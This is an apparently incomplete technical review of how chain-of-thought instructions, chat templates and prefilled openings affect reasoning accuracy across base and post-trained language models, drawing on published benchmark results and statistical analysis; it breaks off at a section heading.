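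Weak arithmetic explains some of the rest. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, UL2 scored 10.1% without written steps and 12.5% with them. When the researchers let a program redo the calculations in those steps, the score rose to 28.3%. UL2 had often set up the right sum but miscalculated it, losing most of the benefit of its reasoning. The same correction added only 1.4 points to the largest GPT-3's score.

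### One sentence in place of demonstrations

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models without demonstrations, using only the sentence "Let's think step by step". In their best-known result, the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that need several steps. Few of the other models came close. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT, which have between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, each lost 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the three smallest post-trained versions of GPT-3 each lost 0.1 to 1.7 points. T0, with 11 billion parameters, gained 0.4 points.

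The most informative comparison in the paper is between three versions of the largest GPT-3, which all seem to have about 175 billion parameters.

| Version | Training | Without the sentence | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model | 3.3% | 19.0% | +15.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | 8.0% | 47.8% | +39.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained on newer data | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |

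If the model sizes are right, training history alone changed the gain from a one-sentence prompt by a factor of almost four. This is better evidence that training history matters than any comparison between companies. It doesn't show which part of the training mattered, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details, a limitation Kojima and colleagues acknowledge.

The model size at which step-by-step reasoning starts to help also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20.3 points from Wei and colleagues' demonstrations but only 3.5 from the sentence "Let's think step by step." The 540-billion-parameter PaLM gained 30.5 points from that sentence on GSM8K but nothing on SVAMP, where it scored 63.1% with or without it. The demonstrations had raised its SVAMP score by 9.6 points.

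Some of the gains came from the wording around the reasoning prompt. After the model had written its reasoning, Kojima and colleagues added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to draw out a final answer. They began the baseline answers in a similar way, which nearly forced the model to answer without reasoning first. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the reasoning prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% when the answer phrase was written for that format, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when the phrase was a plain "The answer is". The 42-point gain arose because the baseline model had mostly failed to answer yes or no with the format-specific phrase. On MultiArith, the same change of phrase only reduced the gain from 61.0 points to 56.6, so that result is much more trustworthy.

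The paper also compares 16 sentences. "Let's think step by step" scored highest at 78.7%, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored slightly below the model's baseline. The comparison used only text-davinci-002, so it can't show whether the sentences would rank in the same order on another model.

### Ten prompts on six models

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested ten prompts on six post-trained models in early 2023. They used 33 questions from each of six multiple-choice datasets covering everyday knowledge, school science and medicine. They scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for getting everything right, so that results on two-option and five-option questions could be compared. The baseline was the question alone.

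The prompts included Kojima and colleagues' sentence and one that an automated search had found, "Let's work this out in a step by step way", followed by a clause about making sure of the answer. The researchers tried the search-found prompt both before and after the question. They wrote the other prompts themselves. One asked the model to rephrase the question first, one asked for every step in painstaking detail, and one asked for a dialogue between a professor and a student.

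| Prompt | Command-XL | Flan-T5-XXL | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| "Work this out", after the question | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| "Work this out", before the question | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
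| Rephrase first | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Every step in detail | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Professor and student | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Two prompts roughly kept their rank across models. The automatically discovered sentence, placed after the question, was among the best three of the ten prompts for every model except Flan-T5, and the dialogue never did better than joint fifth. "Let's think step by step" was the best prompt for GPT-3.5 but the worst for Command-XL. All nine reasoning prompts beat the bare question on GPT-4, but only one did on Flan-T5, by 0.01.

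Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08. The clearest exception is davinci-002, which scored 0.53 with the discovered sentence after the question and 0.33 with nearly the same words before it. A likely reason is that the later sentence came after "Answer:" and so opened the model's reply, while the earlier one was only a request. Position changed the other five models' scores by at most 0.04.

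The davinci-002 results also show that the MultiArith gain from "Let's think step by step" did not carry over to these questions. The paper elsewhere calls this model text-davinci-002, the name of the model that had gained 61 points on MultiArith. Here the same sentence raised its score from 0.41 to 0.42. The questions depended more on knowledge than on calculation, and the baseline left the model free to reason.

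Averaged over the six models tested by Hebenstreit et al., seven of the nine reasoning prompts scored within 0.03 of the bare question, and one of those seven scored below it. Hebenstreit et al. conclude that gains from reasoning prompts are robust across models and datasets, which seems too strong. Their data support a more limited claim, that a few of the prompts rarely do harm and that GPT-4 benefited from all of them.

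### How far the models agree about the prompts

Kendall's W is a standard measure of agreement between rankings. If m judges each rank n objects, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that object i receives, then

W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

where R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if all the judges give the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep the same ranking when a prompt is reworded. It compared up to 16 post-trained models on about 200 paraphrases per task and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every wording gives the same ranking. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. A leaderboard made with one wording is therefore unreliable, especially on the word tasks.

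Testing transfer requires the opposite arrangement, in which the prompts are ranked by their scores on each model. Hebenstreit et al. published the full table of ten prompts and six models, so Kendall's W can be calculated both ways. When the models are ranked under each prompt, W is 0.91, because GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second every time. When the prompts are ranked for each model, W is only 0.33, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2 between two models' rankings. That is slightly more agreement than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04).

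The true agreement is probably higher than 0.33, because sampling error scrambles rankings when scores are this close together, but the two numbers are still far apart. The ranking of a group of models under one prompt predicts much of their ranking under another, whereas the prompt that suits one model is a weak guide to which will suit the next.

### Changing one word or one colon

Small prompt edits can have opposite effects on closely related models. In one task, Mizrahi and colleagues asked models for a word without a given letter, and compared pairs of prompts that differed only in saying "lacks" instead of "excludes". This edit changed accuracy by +12, −4, −28, +46 and −1 points across the five sizes of Flan-T5, in order from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Google trained all five models in much the same way, so neither size nor family predicts the edit's effect.

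The test appears to have had only 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet, because all the accuracies the paper lists for this task are multiples of 1/26. With so few questions, a 10-point change means little, but a 74-point gap between two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the colons, line breaks, capital letters and option numbering in prompts but kept the words the same. The paper tested six models, most of them base models, on 53 classification tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the best and worst layouts typically differed by 7.5 points in accuracy. In an extreme case, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

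Prompt layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout. Both leads were statistically significant in three quarters of those reversals. They report that the performance of formats "only weakly correlates between models", and infer that a layout may not be good or bad in itself.

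Neither study tested reasoning instructions, and both scored answers mechanically, either by matching text or by comparing the probabilities of the options. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring produces much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. The best-scoring layout may therefore differ between models partly because different layouts lead them to answer in a form the scoring program accepts. Such differences would be weak evidence that models need different instructions to reason well.

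Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that someone building a single application compare models using the wording that works best for each, then check the winner on new questions. On a rhyming task, the open models Falcon and Vicuna tied for first place, each scoring 74% with its best wording. Averaged over all wordings, they scored 17% and 15%, so a team that tried only a handful of prompts would probably have rejected both.

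### Higher averages and less consistent answers

By 2025, most models wrote out some reasoning without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much the instruction still helped. They gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 25 times each, with "Think step by step" and with a request to answer directly without explanation or thinking.

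Among five ordinary models, the instruction raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. When a question counted only if the model got it right all 25 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions.

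A model's average can rise while its consistency falls, because gains on hard questions can outweigh small losses on easy ones in the average but not in consistency. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly, and reasoning lowers its chance to 98%. The average barely changes, but the chance of 25 right answers in a row drops from 100% to 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. A hard question that goes from 20% to 50% raises the average much more, but the model will still almost never answer it correctly 25 times in a row. So whether an instruction transfers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 1.5 Pro depends on whether the user needs a good average or consistently correct answers.

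The three reasoning models gained almost nothing. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 points on the all-25 standard. Their replies took 20 to 80% longer, typically another 10 to 20 seconds. The ordinary models' replies took 35 to 600% longer.

In a third condition, the prompt gave no instruction about reasoning and required no particular answer format, and most of the models still wrote a short chain of thought. Much of the measured gain in the ordinary models may therefore reflect the accuracy they lost when told not to reason. Meincke and colleagues advise users to consider leaving a model to its default behaviour, and warn that asking for only the answer can lower accuracy. Rephrasing the step-by-step request made a negligible difference in their tests, which agrees with Ariel and colleagues' later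 finding that close synonyms are interchangeable.

All eight models are old, and the study used only one test. The exact figures may not apply to current models, though the general pattern probably does.

### Built-in thinking switched on and off

Some open models have a switch for their built-in reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, each with its reasoning switched on and off. The prompts and parameters stayed the same, and only a signal in the template changed. Because the switch isn't an instruction, the experiment shows what happens when a model reasons at length but doesn't test whether any wording transfers.

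The test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing an exact number of words. A model passes a prompt if its final answer meets all of that prompt's requirements.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 13.5% |
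| Qwen3 8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 24.4% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 21.6% |
| Hunyuan 7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 23.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 18.9% |

Thinking lowered the score of every Qwen3 model and raised that of three Hunyuan models. This suggests a difference between families, but none of the nine changes is significant by itself. The smallest Qwen3 succeeded on about 45 prompts only with thinking and about 64 only without it, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. The five Qwen3 results are also weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five models answered the same prompts.

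The last column shows that between 10 and 24% of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other, though most of those changes cancelled out in the averages. Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements by how thinking affected them in Qwen3. Thinking helped with "planning" requirements, which involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and hurt performance on "precision" requirements, where one stray character means failure.

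This split in Qwen3 is weak evidence, because the groups were defined using the Qwen3 results. But all four Hunyuan models, which provide an independent test, showed the same split. Thinking raised their planning scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered their precision scores by 5.3 to 9.6. Longer final answers seem to cause much of the precision loss. Among Qwen3 answers of similar length with and without thinking, the loss was about 2 points instead of 8.5.

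Thinking therefore helps the same kinds of requirement in both families, but its overall effect differs. In Qwen3, scores rose 5.3 points on planning requirements and fell 8.5 on precision requirements, so a test with more than about 1.6 times as many planning as precision requirements would have shown a benefit for Qwen3 too (ignoring the remaining requirements, which barely changed). The effects of thinking on particular kinds of question may transfer between models even when the overall gain does not.

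### Size, data and post-training change together

One good counterexample from a panel of models can refute a general claim. The davinci-002 result shows that a sentence's position can strongly affect one model and hardly affect others. Explaining the difference is much harder because any two models in these panels differ in several ways at once.

Flan-T5 did almost as well with the bare question as with any reasoning prompt in Hebenstreit et al.'s study. It was probably the smallest model there, with 11 billion parameters, so its size could be the reason. But its developers had trained it on two of the six datasets, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, and a model trained to answer such questions directly may not need to reason about them. Six models are too few to separate these explanations. GPT-4 and Command-XL, which benefited most from reasoning prompts, have different developers and very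 different scores, and their training data are not public.

Comparing models within one family removes only some of the differences between them. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models usually also receive more training computation, so gains that grow with model size may not be due to the number of parameters. Ariel and colleagues found that the apparent effect of size also depends on the baseline. Comparing the three versions of GPT-3 holds size roughly constant, but their training differs in ways that OpenAI did not describe.

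Post-training also makes a gain of zero hard to interpret, because the instruction may be useless to a chatbot or post-training may have made it redundant. Testing base models avoids part of this problem.

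## The same template given to different base models

Base models show the effect of training history more clearly than post-trained models do. If two base models of about the same size respond differently to a prompt, the most likely cause is the text they were trained on.

The test is imperfect because developers now also include questions with worked answers in pretraining data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the instruction-following ability of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining.

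A base model given only a question may continue with another question. A template makes an answer more likely by presenting the question as part of a conversation, so it should work best on a model trained on many documents in the same format.

### Failing to answer, to finish and to reason

A base model can score badly for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning. To get credit, it must attempt the question, finish before the output limit, give its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises, and be right. If a, f, b and r are the probabilities of these four steps, each given the ones before it, the success rate is

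s = a · f · b · r

A template that raises a from 50% to 100% doubles the success rate even if the model reasons no better than before.

Pass@k can separate some of these failures. Suppose model A attempts each question only 20% of the time but gets 90% of its attempts right. Its pass@1 is 18%, and its pass@32 is over 99%. Model B attempts every question but always solves the same 18% of them, so its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 18%. Model A's pass@1 is low mostly because it fails to answer, whereas model B's is low because it fails to reason. But if a template stops a model from ever answering, pass@k is zero for every k and doesn't measure the model's ability.

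### Three templates on six base models

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues tested six base models: three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and two DeepSeek models with 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from the MATH training set in the R1 template, in the Qwen template, and with no template. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, opens the assistant's thinking section. The Qwen template wraps the question in the Qwen models' chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box.

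A language model judged whether each reply to the bare questions and the templates was an attempt to answer, however poor. The share of replies that were attempts measures *a*, the first factor in the formula. The R1 template raised this share for Llama and for both DeepSeek models. The Qwen2.5 models had their highest share, 100%, with the bare questions. Liu and colleagues call the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base a "nearly pure base model" because it had the lowest share on bare questions.

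Lineage is the best remaining explanation for the split, though three developers are a small sample. Size doesn't explain it, because DeepSeek's smaller model has about as many parameters as two of the Qwen2.5 models. Nor does specialisation, because DeepSeek built that model for mathematics, as Alibaba did two of the three Qwen2.5 models.

The families also differ in their usual wording. Across 40,000 replies per model, phrases such as "double-check" and "check again" were common in the Qwen2.5 models' output, while "think again" was common in Llama's. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining text are the cause. They did not test whether instructions containing a family's usual phrases work better on that family.

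When each was given its most suitable template, all six models found correct solutions to some questions within eight attempts. The Qwen2.5 models had the highest pass@8, ahead of a DeepSeek model roughly a hundred times their size.

Liu and colleagues then compared accuracy across templates for the two Qwen2.5-Math models. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. The models always chose the most probable next token and could generate up to 3,000 tokens.

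| How the question went in | 1.5B, average | 7B, average | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |

The two models rank the four prompts identically, both on average and on MATH-500, so within this lineage the ranking transferred from one size to another. The bare question ranked first, even though both templates contain a reasoning instruction. Each template also adds markers and a required answer format, so this result doesn't show that the instruction itself lowered scores.

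The model that scored 0.0% under the R1 template probably failed to answer, to finish or to give its answer in a recognisable form. A failure to reason is very unlikely, because the same model solves 69% of MATH-500 from the bare questions. Liu and colleagues give no matching accuracy table for Llama or DeepSeek, so the evidence that the R1 template helps those families and hurts Qwen2.5-Math combines answering rates for Llama and DeepSeek with accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math.

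### Why a bare question suits Qwen2.5

Alibaba has disclosed that it used question-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suggest that the company joined each question to its answer with no markers between them. A question given without a template would then resemble the first half of a training document. They inferred this from the scores because they could not inspect the training text.

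Liu and colleagues partly tested the hypothesis on Llama-3.2-3B. They took a version with extra pretraining on mathematical web text and trained it further on questions joined to their answers. After this further training, its average score before any training with rewards fell from 6.0% to 0.14%, apparently under the R1 template. This resembles the collapse of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under the same template, which fits the hypothesis. Giving this Llama bare questions would be a more direct test, but they list no such score.

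Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. A model that has memorised a problem and its solution should also do best without a template, because adding one makes the prompt less like the text it memorised.

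Newer problems help distinguish the two explanations. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B, a general base model, with bare questions and with two Qwen templates that ask for step-by-step reasoning. One template puts the request in the user's message, and the other puts it in a system message, which comes before the user's.

| Test | Bare question | Request in user's message | Request in system message |
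|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.1% | 46.8% | 41.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 34.9% | 32.3% |

The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Its 2025 problems appeared after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so the model could not have memorised them. It still did better with the bare question, which means memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues averaged over 32 runs, but the AIME has only 30 problems, so 8.3% corresponds to two or three of them.

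The templates barely changed the model's GPQA score, which makes it less likely that the model was generally failing to answer. But GPQA is multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

Sampling settings may account for some of the loss on MATH-500. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and the base model scored 46.8% with the template. Zeng and colleagues gave the same model the template with the request in the user's message, but always took the most probable token (temperature 0), and it scored 68.6%. The two evaluations also differ in other ways, including the output limit. The bare question's 23-point advantage at temperature 1 may still be much smaller at temperature 0, perhaps because random choices lead a base model into more errors when the layout is unfamiliar.

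### Training with rewards under different templates

If a template only hides what a model can do, further training should close the gap between scores. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with rewards for correct answers under each of the three conditions. The average scores started at 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, and with a suitable set of training questions, all three reached about 40%. Much of the apparent improvement under the R1 template therefore came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

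The choice of training questions mattered more when the template suited the model badly. Under the R1 template, accuracy levelled off at a lower score when the training questions covered a narrow range. Under the Qwen template, training on simple school arithmetic gave the best result, nearly doubling accuracy on the much harder test questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the arithmetic reinforced correct reasoning the model already had, since arithmetic could hardly have taught it competition mathematics.

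Extra mathematical pretraining changed how much Llama-3.2-3B improved with the same training. The original model's average score rose from 3.3% to 6.8%, and the version pretrained further on mathematical web text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. The version pretrained further on joined questions and answers had the lowest score before training, 0.14%, and the highest afterward, 20.7%. A base model's score under one template can therefore be a very poor predictor of its score after training.

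Training with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, can also improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. In Liu and colleagues' table, replacing the Qwen template with the question alone raised the same Qwen model's score by 18.4 points without any training. These gains are similar in size, which suggests that random rewards may partly correct a poor fit between model and template.

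*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this reading, arguing that the mismatch makes the Qwen base model's starting accuracy look too low. It compares trained models with both the starting model's best score without a template and its pass@16. Random rewards gave the post-trained version of the same Qwen model only marginal gains. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Proposed explanations include memorisation, a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits, and the strength of the starting model.

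The effect isn't confined to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens and decided the rewards by coin toss. When they added the words "Solve the math problem" to the random tokens, the model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome depended on including those words, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 68.5% is a best case, so a typical run would gain less. Even so, the model's starting prompt had drawn out less than a third of the accuracy it could reach without learning from the rewards which answers were right.

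### Simple prompts for weaker base models

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models from four families with reinforcement learning, choosing a simple or complex prompt for each. The simple prompt puts "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" and "Let's think step by step." after it. The complex prompt is the Qwen chat template with a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

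Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) were trained with the simple prompt. In preliminary experiments, the complex prompt had caused models that were poor at following instructions to write large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text early on, which destabilised training. The larger Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small could handle the complex prompt.

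Model size and lineage both seem to matter. Within Qwen2.5, Zeng and colleagues used the simple prompt for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and the more complex one from 7 billion up, but they also used the simple prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, which is larger than Qwen2.5-7B. Each model's published scores come from only one of the prompts, so they don't measure how much accuracy the simpler prompt gained. The finding is about stable training, which is weaker evidence of transfer than measured accuracy gains would be.

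Zeng and colleagues also tested a penalty of −1 for any reply that did not put the answer in the required format. Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer replies without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start but still ended up less accurate than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. Under such a penalty, a model that often gets the format wrong loses reward for many correct solutions.

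They also tracked how often models failed to stop, measured as the share of replies that reached the length limit. For most models this share stayed below 5% during training. Mistral-7B's share was high, and its replies were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Average length alone would have made these replies look like longer reasoning.

Training seems to have done more than make Mistral-Small answer more reliably. Zeng and colleagues measured the model's pass@k on competition problems before and after training, with up to 128 attempts per problem, and the trained model led by 13 to 30 points across this range. If the base model had merely failed to answer on some attempts, as in the invented case of model A, 128 attempts should have closed most of the gap. The remaining difference could be a real improvement in reasoning, or the base model may have failed in the same way every time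 on some problems.

### A chat template that lowered every score

Post-trained models should have an easier time with templates, because their developers trained them on one. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, nevertheless found that adding the model's chat template lowered accuracy on all six models they tested. (They use the label "Base" for a model whose layers run in the normal order, but all six are post-trained.)

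The setting was unusual because the prompt asked for only the final answer to a mathematics problem, in a box, and the models had just 50 tokens. Before testing the template, Westerhoff and colleagues compared this instruction alone with a version that added one solved example, "What is 1+1?" The first two columns of scores below come from 10,000 questions, and the last column from 200.

| Model | Instruction alone | With the 1+1 example | Change when the chat template is added to the example |
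|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3% | 19.3% | −15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 22.6% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 37.0% | −7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 33.7% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 34.8% | −39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.2% | −18.0 |

An example like 1+1 can't teach a model mathematics, so the gains in the middle column must come from better-formatted answers. With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5-3B left out the box in 99.5% of its replies. Qwen3-8B nearly always produced a box, but in 43.8% of its replies it copied the placeholder word "ANSWER" from the instruction instead of giving an answer. Two models from the same developer therefore failed in different ways on the same prompt, and adding one example fixed both problems.

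With 200 questions, the losses of 0.5 and 2 points in the last column could easily be due to chance, but those of 15 points or more are unlikely to be. Qwen3-32B fell from 40% to 1% when Westerhoff and colleagues added the template. This doesn't show that chat templates suit the model badly, because it scored 51.4% inside its chat template when the instructions were worded differently and the 1+1 example was set out as an earlier exchange in the conversation. That was its best result under the six prompts they compared.

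Qwen3-32B often began to reason even though the prompt requested only the answer, and the 50-token limit then cut it off. Under that limit and without the chat template, it answered 16.6% of the second-hardest group of questions correctly, and 58.6% of its replies contained no boxed answer. When Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose to 70.6% and only 2.6% of replies lacked a boxed answer. Among replies with a boxed answer, accuracy rose from about 40% to 72%. The higher limit therefore helped the model both to finish its replies and to reason before answering.

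### Base models that need no demonstrations

By late 2026, some base models could solve competition problems from the problem text alone. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on its new base model, compares it with several other open base models. Given no demonstrations and 32 attempts at each AIME 2026 problem, the Yandex model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B each solved 96.7% of the problems, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super solved 90.0%.

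Not every recent base model works well without demonstrations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored close to zero on the hard tasks in every setting that Yandex tried without them, and GLM-4.5-Air also did much worse. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash can reason when it has a pattern to continue. With demonstrations, it solved 80.7% of MATH-500 and 38.1% of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Its near-zero scores are therefore mostly failures to begin or finish a solution, and sampling more answers from the bare question would not have revealed its ability.

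For the other three models, Yandex reports LiveCodeBench scores both with one demonstration and with none.

| Base model | Total parameters | One demonstration, pass@1 | No demonstration, pass@1 | No demonstration, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI | 80 billion | 50.5% | 60.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 50.4% | 51.9% | 82.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 50.4% | 34.7% | 59.8% |

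With a demonstration, the three models look equally good. Without one, the first gains about 10 points, the second hardly changes and the third loses about 16. The comparison isn't exact, because Yandex used a temperature of 0 with the demonstration and 1 without it, along with a penalty on repeated tokens. Part of the spread may come from random sampling lowering some models' scores more than others'. The order doesn't follow size, since the largest of the three did worst without a demonstration and the smallest nearly matched the Yandex model at pass@8.

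The length of the demonstrations also matters. On MATH-500, longer written solutions in the demonstrations generally raised scores, though by different amounts for different models, so Yandex chose demonstrations that worked consistently well across several models. On harder problems, Yandex found that demonstrations can limit a model's reasoning to the length of the examples, so it left them out. This may also explain some of Liu and colleagues' 2025 results. Compared with giving the question alone, adding four solved examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 7 points on MATH-500 but by 23 on problems from the AMC, another American school competition, where the model's scores were lower.

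Some base models may manage without demonstrations because they were trained on many problems followed by long solutions, so they have less need of an example to show that a solution comes next. Yandex ended its model's pretraining with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and records of models using tools, about 1.5% of the total, and reports that testing without demonstrations is especially informative after this stage. Comparing the companies' models can't confirm this explanation, because they also differ in architecture, size and the rest of their training text.

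## Experiments that edit the training data

Researchers can test more directly why a prompt works on one model and not another by changing one phrase in the training text, retraining the same model, and checking whether it responds differently to that phrase. Wang and colleagues published such experiments in October 2026. They first looked for short openings that make base models reason, then edited the training text that seemed to give those openings their effect.

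### The opening and the rest of the reply

The formula p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c) separates how likely a model is to begin its reply to prompt x in a certain way, c, from how likely it is to then write y. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 replies that the base model Olmo 3 7B wrote to MATH-500 problems and sorted them by how they began.

| Opening | Share of replies | Right |
|---|---|---|
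| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives the model's success rate: 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5%. The model could apparently score much higher by using the first opening, the blank line, more often. It may use the blank line more on easy problems, but that can't fully explain the higher success rate of those replies. On the 340 problems where the model used both the blank line and some other opening, the replies with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often.

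After the blank line, 95% of replies began with "Okay" and usually worked through the problem at length, with checks. After a single new line, the most common next word was "Answer", and 14% of those replies were correct.

### Choosing an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues tested openings directly by prefilling them. They found candidates with a beam search, which builds openings one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones at each step, in this case 40. They averaged the probabilities over 100 practice problems, stopped the search at two tokens, and used the 20 most probable openings as candidates.

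They then sampled 16 replies to each of 30 problems with each candidate and chose the opening whose answers agreed most. They measured agreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that give answer a, and replies with no answer count as one shared answer. Suppose that with one opening, 14 of 16 replies to the baker question say 28 and two say 16. The entropy is 0.875 × 0.19 + 0.125 × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits. With another opening, eight say 28, four say 16, two say 52 and two give no answer, which makes 1.75 bits. The first opening wins, and nobody needed to know that 28 is correct.

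The best prefill for Olmo 3 7B was a blank line followed by "Okay", which averaged 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits with no prefill. In a wider check of 500 openings, it ranked eighth on MATH-500, scoring 77.3%, while the best opening scored 78.4%.

Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, since 16 identical wrong answers also have an entropy of zero. The opening "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo's 20 candidates, yet only 6.3% of replies with that opening were right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest-entropy candidate was the token that ends a document, presumably because empty replies agree perfectly. The method discards openings that raise the share of replies with no recognisable answer by more than 10 percentage points, but Llama's share was already 94%, so no opening could raise it that much.

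### Gains by model and prompt

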